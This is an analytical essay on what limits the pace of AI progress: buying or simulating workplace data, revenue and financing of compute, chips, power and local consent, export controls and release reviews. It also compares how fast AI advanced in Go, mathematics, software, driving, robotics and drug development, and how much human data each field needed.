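None of these deals gave an AI developer a record of how a company does its daily work, and they are easier to make than deals that would. Reddit's posts were already public, and it could license them to two AI companies without helping a rival forum. UK Biobank exists to share its data with researchers, so it had no commercial secrets to protect. Its deal still suggests a compromise for companies that do have secrets. They could keep their newest records private and sell those that are a few years old, which are less useful to competitors but still show how people did the work.

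AI companies can also buy a whole company to get its records. SpaceX owns Cursor, which gives it a continuing supply of records of how programmers work, so it no longer has to bargain with Cursor over them. But many of those records belong to Cursor's customers, and SpaceX still needs their permission. Buying companies one at a time would also be a slow way to cover hundreds of occupations.

AI developers rely much more on simulating workplaces and hiring people who have worked in them than on buying companies' records. Deeptune, which Mercor bought in 2026, spent two years recreating hundreds of business applications in which AI agents can practise. Former employees can supply the tasks for the agents and the criteria for grading them. A bank that refuses to sell its records can't stop its former analysts from teaching a model how to value a company. But the analysts can't lawfully take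 the bank's confidential files, and what they know about its clients and systems becomes less useful every year after they leave.

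## How revenue, finance and government set the pace of scaling

AI companies pay for experts and simulated offices out of the same budget as their chips, and the chips cost far more. The money comes from customers, or from investors who expect customers to pay later. Governments and local residents affect where a company can put its chips and when it can sell its models. A company that needed no new human data would still depend on all these groups for its computing power.

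### From customers' payments to larger training runs

You and Bye (2026), in *An update on AI’s most important number*, describe a feedback loop between revenue and compute. It works roughly like this:

1. Customers pay to use the current models.
2. Their payments, and the larger payments that investors expect later, attract shareholders and lenders.
3. The company uses the money to rent or buy chips, along with buildings and power for them.
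4. Researchers use some of the chips for larger training runs and more experiments. The rest serve customers.
5. Better models bring in more revenue.

The combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic rose from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion by August. Anthropic's compute spending rose from $433 million in 2023 to almost $40 billion a year now. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, this spending is growing fourfold a year, compared with threefold at OpenAI.

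Companies have to order chips long before they know their revenue, so expectations matter as much as sales. In an interview covered by The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei suggests OpenAI doesn't "really understand the risks"* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company would go bankrupt if it bought $1 trillion of compute starting at the end of 2027 and its revenue came to only $800 billion. Forecasting the right growth a year too early would be enough to cause this.

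Customers also use the chips they help pay for, so selling more brings in money for next year's research but can leave fewer chips for research this year. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) estimates that the number of tokens the world can generate is growing three- to fourfold a year, while demand is growing about tenfold. Anthropic schedules training around customers' busiest hours, according to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026).

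### How long outside money could cover a gap

Until recently, Anthropic's revenue grew much faster than its compute costs. As a share of sales, those costs fell from 251% in early 2025 to 48% in the second quarter of 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Don’t expect supersize profits from Anthropic any time soon* (2026). In the third quarter, the share rose to 58%. Dina (2026), in *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal*, reports that about half of that quarter's compute came from short-term deals, which cost significantly more. TechCrunch thought the change was more likely to be temporary than a lasting problem.

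*Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports revenue of $17 billion and operating costs of $17.5 billion. About $3.1 billion of those costs were stock-based pay and a charge for matching employees' donations, neither of which used cash. Compute and infrastructure cost $9.9 billion, which leaves $4.5 billion in other cash costs, or about 26% of revenue. If that share stays the same, Anthropic can spend up to about 74% of its revenue on compute before it needs outside money.

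At the end of September it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit. The table shows how long this would last if the compute bill kept quadrupling every year:

| Yearly revenue growth | Time until $146.6 billion runs out | With another $80 billion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fourfold | No gap opens | No gap opens |
| Threefold | 2.2 years | 2.4 years |
| Twofold | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |
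| None | 1.4 years | 1.7 years |

With threefold growth, the shortfall is about $2 billion a quarter after one year and $46 billion a quarter after two, so another $80 billion, roughly what Anthropic raised in its share offering, would cover it for only two or three more months. Outside finance can cover a shortfall for about two years, but after that compute spending can't grow much faster than revenue.

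The calculation leaves out new borrowing, interest and the cost of buying equipment outright. It also assumes that enough chips will be available. After two years of fourfold growth, Anthropic alone would be spending more than $600 billion a year on compute. Analysts expect Meta, Amazon, Oracle, Google and Microsoft together to invest well over $1 trillion in 2027, according to Understanding AI's *19 charts that explain the state of AI* (2026). A shortage of chips or power would probably slow Anthropic before it ran out of money.

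### Why lenders have been willing to pay

Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) examined whether a shortage of finance would slow the growth of compute, using Anthropic as a test case. In November 2025, when its annualised revenue was less than $9 billion, Anthropic announced plans to invest $50 billion in American computing infrastructure. By August 2026, Epoch could identify nearly $50 billion of debt connected with the project, much of it arranged before Anthropic's revenue rose sharply.

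About $34.5 billion of this was for Google's AI chips (TPUs). A company created for the deal borrows the money, buys the chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's payments go towards the debt. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom, which supplies the chips, can take over the lease or have the chips sold, and it covers most of the lenders' remaining losses on $30 billion of the debt.

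Investors without that protection lent $4.5 billion at 8.5% interest, while the largest protected group lent $24 billion at 5.75%. On $24 billion, the difference of 2.75 percentage points comes to $660 million a year. Epoch treats this as the most that Broadcom's promise could be worth, because the protected lenders are also repaid first.

The buildings are financed in a similar way. Developers of five sites borrowed about $15.2 billion for data centres that will supply Anthropic through a company called Fluidstack, and Google will cover part of the lenders' losses if Fluidstack stops paying rent.

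Epoch concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on compute, and events since August support this. Dina reports that banks and the investment firm Blackstone agreed in October to fund another $63 billion of chips for Anthropic, with Broadcom again covering losses.

The evidence is weaker for a downturn. If demand for AI fell so far that Anthropic couldn't pay, Broadcom would also be losing sales, and used AI chips would fetch less. Amazon and Google are tied even more closely to Anthropic because they invest in it, sell it computing power and resell Claude, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books on what it costs* (2026). These companies can reassure lenders while business is good, but they face many of the same risks as Anthropic.

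Lenders also expect Anthropic to repay them from future sales. Its long-term commitments of roughly $900 billion run through 2045, and it can't cancel most of them, according to Muppidi and Huang, in *Future in motion*. Estimates of the revenue this requires vary widely:

- The Financial Times calculated that Anthropic would need $602 billion a year to earn a 20% return on roughly $1 trillion of commitments, as Mint's *Anthropic's $1 trillion AI bet* explains. This treats all the commitments as money already invested, although they run for about 15 years.
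- The research firm Exponential View argues that growth of about 2% a month through 2030 would cover Anthropic's costs, Understanding AI reports. From October's annualised revenue of $81 billion, that comes to about $220 billion a year by the end of 2030.

The first target is closer to what shareholders might want before they provide more money. The second is the better guide to whether Anthropic can keep its chips, because meeting it only requires covering costs.

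### The share offering and the autumn sell-off

Investors' expectations rose and fell in November 2026. Technology shares fell sharply early in the month, with the Nasdaq Composite dropping 5.5% on 5 November, according to The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (2026). Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026) mentions worries about financing, returns on AI spending, and whether the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections would slow data centre construction.

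Anthropic still raised more than it had planned. Its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 17 November, proposed selling 825 million shares at $70 to $78, which would have raised about $61 billion at the middle of the range. Two days later the company went public, selling 980 million shares at $83 and raising about $81 billion, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). The shares fell below $83 within a week, but by 4 December they were about 45% above that price, Fortune reported.

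So a general fall in AI shares didn't stop the leading company from raising money. OpenAI had a harder time. Its latest funding round raised $11 billion of the $30 billion it had hoped for, according to Understanding AI.

When a company's share price falls, raising new money becomes more expensive, though the company keeps what it has already raised. If its shares lose a quarter of their value, it must sell a third more of them to raise the same amount. This now matters even for some of the richest developers, because Amazon, Google, Meta and Oracle all invest more than their operations bring in and need outside capital. Their investment was still growing quickly in the third quarter, before the worst of the sell-off, and it is too early to tell whether lower share prices will reduce the number of chips they buy.

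### Chips, power and local consent

Chips and power plants take time to build, even when financing is available. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that the computing power of newly sold AI chips has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Leading laboratories' computing power has grown faster because they have taken a larger share of the total. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined share of the world's working AI compute at 15% to 20% at the end of 2025.

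That can't go on for long. If the two companies started with 20% of the world's AI compute, and their compute grew fourfold a year while the world's grew 2.5-fold, they would need all of it by mid-2029. Epoch estimates that to keep up fourfold growth after that, worldwide investment would have to more than double every year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion. It thinks this would be possible only if AI began to speed up the whole economy dramatically.

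Scarcity also raises chip prices. Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *Why compute might get 10x more expensive in coming years*, notes that short-term prices have risen more than 40% since February, and that Google reportedly pays SpaceX about twice the current short-term price. Higher prices therefore account for some of the fourfold growth in Anthropic's spending, although newer chips also do more work per dollar.

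Suitable sites for data centres are harder to find than land because each needs a large power connection, permits, equipment and builders. Anthropic spread its work across several developers partly because each already had some of these. In September, Anthropic's compute chief, Tom Brown, said there was a huge shortage of power and labour. Muppidi and Huang report that the company has looked into converting old coal plants and factories.

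Construction also adds delay. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that a very large data centre takes one to three years to build. The first stage of the Colossus site in Memphis took only 122 days, but Epoch expected Meta's much larger Hyperion site to take four or five years.

Local opposition could lengthen these delays. Many candidates in the midterm elections campaigned against data centres, and the Democrats won both houses of Congress. Big Technology's *Anthropic’s IPO and Our Collective Leap Of Faith* (2026) includes a hostile post by Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, which shows that opposition isn't confined to one party. If one town refuses a permit, the project may just move elsewhere. Refusals in many places at once would affect national growth much more, because the United States has more than 70% of the world's AI compute.

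### Export controls and release rules

The United States restricts sales of its most advanced AI chips to China, which limits training and deployment there. Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Some restricted chips seem to reach China anyway. In 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, which Epoch AI considers consistent with smuggling.

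Chinese developers have fallen behind by much less than one might expect from the difference in chips. In October, a Chinese model, GLM-5.3, was the best openly downloadable model at cybersecurity, and Epoch judged it six to seven months behind the best closed models. This shows that a shortage of chips needn't leave a follower far behind. It is weaker evidence of how quickly a leader could advance with so few chips, because followers can copy methods and train on a leader's answers.

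American rules also began to affect model releases in 2026. At the start of June, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) described an expected executive order that might make companies share new models with regulators. The order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to models up to 30 days before release. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that companies now need a licence in practice.

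The withdrawal can't have reduced Anthropic's scaling budget much. Nineteen days of revenue at the second quarter's average rate is about $2.4 billion, and the actual loss was presumably far smaller because customers could still use other Claude models. A year-long ban would do much more financial damage, especially to a company with fixed payments to make.

A short review before each release also does little to slow the development of new models. If a company finishes a model every four months and each one waits 30 days for review, customers get every model a month late. The models still arrive four months apart, because the company can train the next one during the review. Reviews would set the pace only if they also covered internal use, or if the next model needed data from customers using the previous one.

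| Limit | Training and research | Deployment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weak revenue or expensive finance | Fewer chips for experiments | Fewer chips to serve customers |
| Power and local consent | Delay new sites | Delay new sites |
| Chip export controls | Limit developers in the affected country | Limit services that run there |
| Release reviews and withdrawals | Indirect, through lost revenue and user data | Direct |

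### Progress on chips already installed

One objection is that most of these limits apply to growth in computing power. A laboratory in a software intelligence explosion wouldn't need another power connection or planning permit. Epoch also expects progress to continue if compute grows more slowly, because companies can train new models and improve their methods on the chips they have.

This is largely right about new construction and release rules that don't restrict internal use. It is less convincing about money, because Anthropic rents most of its chips and has to keep paying for them.

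Anthropic's September reserves and the $80 billion from the share offering add up to about $227 billion. Its compute and other cash costs were $14.4 billion in the third quarter. If all its customers left tomorrow and it kept spending at that rate, the money would last almost four years. But according to an accounting firm cited by the Financial Times, about $700 billion of Anthropic's commitments fall due over the next five years. That averages $140 billion a year. If Anthropic had to pay at that rate and its other costs stayed the same, the money would run out in about 17 months.

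Whether that is long enough depends on how fast software improves. In the earlier example, with *r* at 1.2 and a first doubling of six months, ten doublings of software efficiency take 35 months. Anthropic could pay for 35 months at its present size, but its committed spending would leave time for only three doublings. If the first doubling took one month instead, all ten would take about six months, which Anthropic could pay for at either level of spending.

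These times are rough estimates. The commitments probably start below their average and rise later, and Anthropic can cancel some of them, including a large contract with SpaceX. On the other hand, the reserves include credit that banks might not extend to a company without customers. Anthropic could also lose its leased TPUs if it stopped paying for them, so a laboratory can't necessarily count on keeping chips that are already installed.

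The objection is more persuasive for Google than for Anthropic or OpenAI. Google owns most of the chips it uses and has large businesses outside AI, so its laboratory could keep working for much longer without selling a model.

### Internal use in place of customers

A laboratory can also be its own customer. Rai reports in *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* that Anthropic's own use of Claude, valued at the prices it charges others, passed its monthly staff costs (excluding stock-based pay) in April 2026. The value of that use rose more than 250-fold between January and September, doubling about once a month. Epoch AI found that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents grew at a similar rate.

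The supply of chips soon limits such growth. In mid-July, research by AI used about 12% of Anthropic's research compute, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). If the number of chips stayed fixed, three more doublings would raise that share to 96%. After that, AI could do more research only by becoming more efficient or by getting more chips.

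A company's internal use of its own models can replace some of what customers provide. It gives the company feedback on coding and AI research, and it may speed up development of the next model. But it brings in no cash, and the value that Rai reports is what Anthropic would have charged an outside customer.

Taking chips from customers for this work is also expensive. Downing reported that less than a third of Anthropic's compute bill went to serving customers, so each dollar spent on serving brought in more than $5 on average in the first half of 2026. The last few customers may bring in less than the average, but a company that moved most of its serving chips to research would give up far more revenue than the chips cost.

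Investors could fund internal research for a while if they expected a large enough return. In its share offering, Anthropic sold less than 5% of the company and raised enough for about two years of compute at the present rate. thezvi, reading the prospectus, describes "closing the loop", or using AI to improve AI, as the company's core business plan. So investors have already funded something close to this, but they did so when revenue was growing more than tenfold a year. They would probably pay much less for a lab that had stopped selling its models, unless it could show them in some other way how good its AI had become.

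## Fields that advanced with little human data and fields that waited for it

Companies have put a lot of money and computing power into applying AI to many fields, but some fields have advanced much faster than others. During 2026, AI resolved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics within months. A drug that Insilico Medicine had found with AI by early 2021 didn't begin its final stage of trials until September 2026. To compare fields, it helps to ask whether people had left a record of the work itself, whether a program could check success, how soon feedback arrived, and what people still contributed.

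| Field | Record of the work | Automatic check | Time to feedback | What people still contribute |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Go | Many thousands of games, which later programs didn't need | The rules | Minutes | Rules, learning method |
| Mathematics and theoretical computer science | Published proofs, with few of the false starts | Proof checker | Seconds to hours | Problems, existing theory, some guidance |
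| Software | Public code and its history of changes | Tests, for part of what matters | Seconds to hours | Tasks, tests, review |
| Driving | Plenty of video and steering data | Only partial | Seconds for a mistake, years for a death rate | Supervised driving, safety testing |
| Handling objects with robots | Very little until companies paid for it | Often none | Seconds to minutes | Demonstrations, resetting the scene |
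| Drug development | Papers, laboratory data, trial results | None for benefit to patients | Months to years | Patients, doctors, experiments |

### Go with and without human games

DeepMind's program AlphaGo learned first from human games. In *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) trained a neural network to predict experts' moves in about 30 million positions from online games. The network then improved by playing against earlier versions of itself. In March 2016, AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, by four games to one.

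Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, started with random moves and never saw a human game. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge*, trained it by repeating four steps:

1. The network looks at a position and gives each possible move a probability, *p*. It also estimates who will win, *v*.
2. A search program explores the most promising continuations and produces better move probabilities, π.
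3. The program plays a whole game against itself in this way. The rules decide the result, *z*, which is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss.
4. Training adjusts the network to reduce (*z* − *v*)² − Σ π log *p*, plus a small penalty for large parameters.

The first part of the formula improves the network's evaluation of positions, and the second trains it to imitate the search. The search plays better than the network alone, so the network can improve by imitating it, without any help from people. On the Elo scale, where a 400-point lead means winning about ten games for every loss, the final network scored 3,055 without search and 5,185 with it.

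AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself over three days, then won 100 games to none against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol. Someone who played ten games a day for 50 years would play about 180,000. The program therefore needed far more games to learn Go than a human professional does, but this hardly mattered because each extra game required only computing time.

DeepMind also trained a similar network on human Go games. It was stronger at first and predicted professionals' moves better, but the self-taught version overtook it within 24 hours. AlphaZero later used almost the same method to beat the best existing programs at chess and the Japanese game shogi. People supplied the rules and the learning method, but no examples of good play.

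A system can also learn from its first game of Go, because even random play produces a winner. Most work lacks this advantage. Random text, for example, is almost never working software or a valid proof, so self-play for language models usually starts from a model pretrained on human writing.

### The mathematics results of autumn 2026

DeepMind's AlphaProof, which solved Olympiad problems in 2024, came between AlphaZero and today's general models. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes how AlphaProof first learned from code, mathematical text and human-written proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. It then practised on about 80 million formal problems. A model had produced these from roughly a million human-written problems in ordinary language, an average of about 80 from each.

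General language models soon went much further. In May 2026, an OpenAI model resolved the Erdős unit distance conjecture. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* describes this as the first somewhat famous problem solved by a language model. Six months later, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how closely the distribution of prime numbers follows a known formula.

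Alpöge found the proof with Claude. His account, reproduced in thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, shows some of what each contributed. Alpöge had them combine two ideas in a simplified setting, then identified the right setting for the real problem. The argument descends from Sergei Stepanov's proof of a simpler version of the hypothesis, which relies on multiplicity, a notion that is hard to find in the whole numbers. Alpöge and Claude imitated it with a chain of operations called theta lifts, and Claude proposed making the chain surprisingly long. Alpöge says Claude far outpaced him near the end.

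The proof was 17 million lines of Lean. *The Strange, Dark Tale* (Singal, 2026) reports that the organisations behind Lean and Mathlib, its main library of proofs, declared full confidence in it the next day. Human referees might have needed years to check a conventional proof of that length. Understanding the argument is slower, and people are still working on it. Shorter versions have helped, including one of 76,000 lines, according to Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?*.

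AI needed less guidance to refute the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which concerned 3-SAT. A 3-SAT problem asks whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of conditions with three variables each. Trying every choice for *n* variables takes 2^*n* steps, and the hypothesis was that any method needs at least 2^(*cn*) steps in the worst case, for some constant *c* above zero. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives a method in which the exponent in the number of steps grows more slowly than *n*. An internal Claude model found the core algorithm on 16 October with no human input. OpenAI's AI had also refuted the hypothesis, with a proof in Lean. Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) reports that researchers posted simpler proofs within days.

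These were the best-known of many such results. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 had been resolved in the previous six months, more than were resolved between 1992 and 2025.

### What mathematicians still supplied

On 6 October, OpenAI released papers reporting progress on 372 open problems, about 9% of the 4,000 it had posed to its agents. The average result took as much computing as three hours of reasoning with OpenAI's public models, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026). *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) estimates the cost of that computing at very roughly $100 to $1,000. OpenAI told Scientific American that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent, according to Engadget's *OpenAI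 just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*.

People therefore contributed very little new work to each result, but the models relied heavily on mathematics that people had already done. Roman Sauer, a mathematician quoted in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), recognised one of his favourite techniques, and two papers that used it, in the solutions to two very different problems. He found the solutions deeply creative. One would expect this from a system that was trained on almost everything written and can connect distant parts of it.

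For a laboratory working alone, this kind of dependence matters less than it may seem, because the laboratory already has the mathematical literature and doesn't have to wait for more. Nobody has trained a leading model without that literature, so the results don't show whether AI could rediscover mathematics on its own, as AlphaGo Zero rediscovered Go strategy without human games.

People also choose the problems and check that each formal statement matches the original question. A proof checker can only confirm that a proof of the formal statement is valid. Tom's Guide's *AI agents reportedly solved more than 2,600 math problems in a weekend* describes a public website, Left to Solve, where some agents produced valid proofs of mistranslated problems. Checking the statements takes far less time than finding the proofs, but that time grows with the number of results.

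Defector argues that mathematicians form new conjectures while struggling with old ones, so solving the old ones quickly could make good problems scarcer. AI can generate endless statements to prove, but it is less clear how well it can tell which are worth proving. A laboratory that only wants problems to train AI on may need hard theorems but not important ones.

### Software and the time horizon

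Software has a better written record than almost any other kind of work, and tests can check much of it. Its progress is also unusually well measured. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the measure. METR pays skilled professionals to do self-contained tasks in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then runs each model on the same tasks and fits a curve:

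chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*s*)

Here *t* is the time a task takes a person, *s* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, and *h* is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. Among tasks that take people 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

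The horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks an AI system can complete, not how long it can work unattended. METR's professionals start each task with little background knowledge, so someone who already knew the project would probably finish a two-hour task in less time.

Kinniment and colleagues found in November 2026 that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year. This growth rate is more certain than the length of the horizons. ErnestScribbler's *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, but the horizons could be too high or too low by a factor of 2.3.

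A constant doubling time does not mean a constant improvement in ability. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that going from a time horizon of 3 minutes to 30 minutes was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

The trend is relevant to the forecast shortage of text. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, the journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026) puts GPT-4's horizon in 2023 at about 4 minutes. His figures imply about 6 hours for GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, a 90-fold increase. The horizon therefore doubled about every five months while, as thezvi noted, OpenAI's pretraining loss barely changed.

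So far, a shortage of text has not prevented rapid progress on checkable software tasks. The gains came mostly from post-training, so they don't refute Epoch's estimate of the text supply. Developers may now need practice tasks and expert demonstrations instead of more text. But pretraining began improving again in 2026, so text and the methods for learning from it could still matter a great deal.

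METR's investigation of Anthropic gives a second reason to doubt that data alone drives the trend. According to Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR thought that a large new collection of data might have started the company's acceleration, but that the data couldn't explain why the acceleration lasted. This is stronger evidence against a one-time gain in data than against a steady flow of data purchases.

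### Self-driving cars

Human driving produces an enormous amount of data, because a car can store what its cameras saw and how the driver steered and braked. But good drivers rarely drift halfway out of their lane, so the recordings contain few examples of how to recover. A self-driving system could learn this from its own mistakes, but on a public road a mistake can kill someone. Simulation helps, provided that the simulated drivers and pedestrians react as real ones would.

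Patel argues in the Dwarkesh Podcast essay that Waymo and Tesla have needed at least 1,000 to 10,000 times as much data as a teenager, even if the teenager's first 16 years count as data. That ratio looks too high for Waymo's real driving. Its cars had driven 127 million miles without a human driver by September 2025. At an average of 15 miles an hour, that is about 8.5 million hours, or 90 times the waking hours in 16 years. Including supervised and simulated driving would raise the ratio, and Tesla can also collect data from its customers' cars.

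Proving that a car is safe takes even longer than teaching it to drive. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, used the American death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. A self-driving car with the same rate, *r*, would have an e^(−*rm*) chance of driving *m* miles without a death, which falls to 5% at *m* = ln(20)/*r*, or 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. A single death during the test, even one that another driver caused, would raise the distance to about 435 million miles.

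A larger fleet shortens the wait, and crashes that are less serious provide evidence sooner. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) compared 56.7 million driverless Waymo miles with human driving in the same areas and found 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries. At its 2025 pace, Waymo would reach 275 million miles early in 2027, but it may have done so already because its service has grown since. In February 2026 it reported more than 400,000 rides a week in six American metropolitan areas.

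Google started its self-driving car project in 2009, but the public could not ride without a safety driver until 2020. The cars now work in the cities where Waymo offers them. The main causes of the delay were too little safe practice in rare situations and too few miles driven to judge the results, though sensors, maps and regulators also played a part.

### Robots that walk and robots that handle objects

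Robots learned to walk with almost no human data. In *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2021) simulated thousands of copies of a four-legged robot on one graphics processor. The robot learned to walk on flat ground after less than four minutes of training and on uneven ground after 20, and the learned controller also worked on a real robot. Simulators can model a foot's contact with the ground well enough, and it is easy to check whether the robot has fallen.

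Teaching robots to handle objects has been much harder, because cloth, food and cables are difficult to simulate and, until recently, hardly anyone recorded the movements and forces people use to handle them. Companies now collect demonstrations by having people operate robots remotely or wear sensors. Generalist AI reported in November 2025 that it had 270,000 hours of such data and was adding 10,000 hours a week.

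Money alone doesn't seem to be the obstacle. At the supplier's estimate of $80 to $150 an hour, a million hours would cost $80 million to $150 million, at most 1.5% of what Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. Patel says companies have already collected millions of hours, but that this still isn't enough for complex, open-ended tasks. He also says a person can learn to operate an unfamiliar robot arm remotely within hours. If so, the hardware can already do much more than its software gets it to do.

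More varied training data may help robots more than additional hours of it. Physical Intelligence's *π0.5* (2025) trained a household robot with only about 400 hours of data from mobile robots in homes, plus a much larger mixture of web data and demonstrations from other robots. As the number of homes in the training data rose to about 100, the robot's performance in an unfamiliar home approached that of a model trained in that home. The tasks were fairly simple, such as putting dishes in a sink, but the result suggests that getting robots to work in new places may be easier than Patel's figures imply.

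### Drugs and the length of a trial

Biology has advanced quickly where researchers had already built a large record to check predictions against. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 learned to predict protein shapes from roughly 170,000 structures that scientists had worked out in laboratories over several decades. Researchers have no comparable record for predicting what an untested drug will do in patients.

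Insilico Medicine used AI to choose a biological target for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs, and to design a molecule against it. The company announced the molecule, now called rentosertib, in February 2021, after less than 18 months of work. *A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* (Xu, Ren et al., 2025) reports a later 12-week trial with 71 patients. The amount of air patients could breathe out rose by an average of 98 millilitres at the highest dose and fell by an average of 20 millilitres with a placebo.

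That was encouraging, but each group had only about 18 patients. The first patient in the Phase 3 trial, a larger test of whether the drug works, received a dose on 9 September 2026. In *Insilico Medicine Doses First Patient in GENESIS-IPF-3...* (2026), the lead investigator expects approval to take three to four years if things go well. On that schedule, the drug would be approved about nine years after the molecule was found. Even if AI had found the molecule instantly, the whole process would be only about a seventh shorter.

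Trials of drugs for this disease often follow patients for a year because the lungs deteriorate slowly. Better AI could choose drugs that are more likely to work, recruit patients faster or test more drugs at once, but none of this would shorten a one-year trial. An early measurement that reliably predicted later benefit would shorten trials, but researchers would first need long trials to show that it was reliable. Progress is therefore limited mainly by time, and buying more existing data would do little to speed it up.

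### Differences that have nothing to do with data

Case histories are useful for testing general claims. Go shows that AI doesn't always need human examples, and driving shows that a huge record of human work isn't always enough. But we can't use them to measure how much each of the four factors affects a field's speed, because the fields also differ in laws, equipment, funding and tolerance for mistakes.

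Differences in tolerance for mistakes may explain much of why AI advanced sooner in some fields than in others. OpenAI's agents made no publishable progress on more than 3,600 of the problems it gave them, but these failures wasted only computing time. A car that completed only 9% of its journeys would be useless. Even with unlimited data, AI would be ready for mathematics sooner than for driving, because in mathematics one success can make up for hundreds of failures.

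Comparisons within a field avoid some of these problems. DeepMind's test with human Go games changed little except the data, and the same kind of robot can be used for walking and for handling objects. In physics, which relies on both deduction and experiment, Defector reports that an OpenAI researcher used 400 million tokens without producing a realistic quantum theory of gravity. That many tokens is at least 20 times what Leech and colleagues estimate for an average result in the October release. But people have also failed at that problem for decades, so the shortage of experimental data may not explain the failure.

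Another approach is to compare how the same models do at different kinds of work. In August, Ajeya Cotra of METR scored her January predictions in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence (2026). Progress in mathematics was well ahead of her predictions, while video and logistics were roughly on track. Claude Fable had finished the video game Pokémon FireRed in about 50 hours of play, but Cotra knew of no AI system that had organised a 100-guest wedding from start to finish. The models were much the same, so general ability can't explain the difference. A wedding takes months and has no automatic check, which fits the pattern, but it also requires a couple willing to risk letting an AI agent try, and caterers and photographers who will deal with it.
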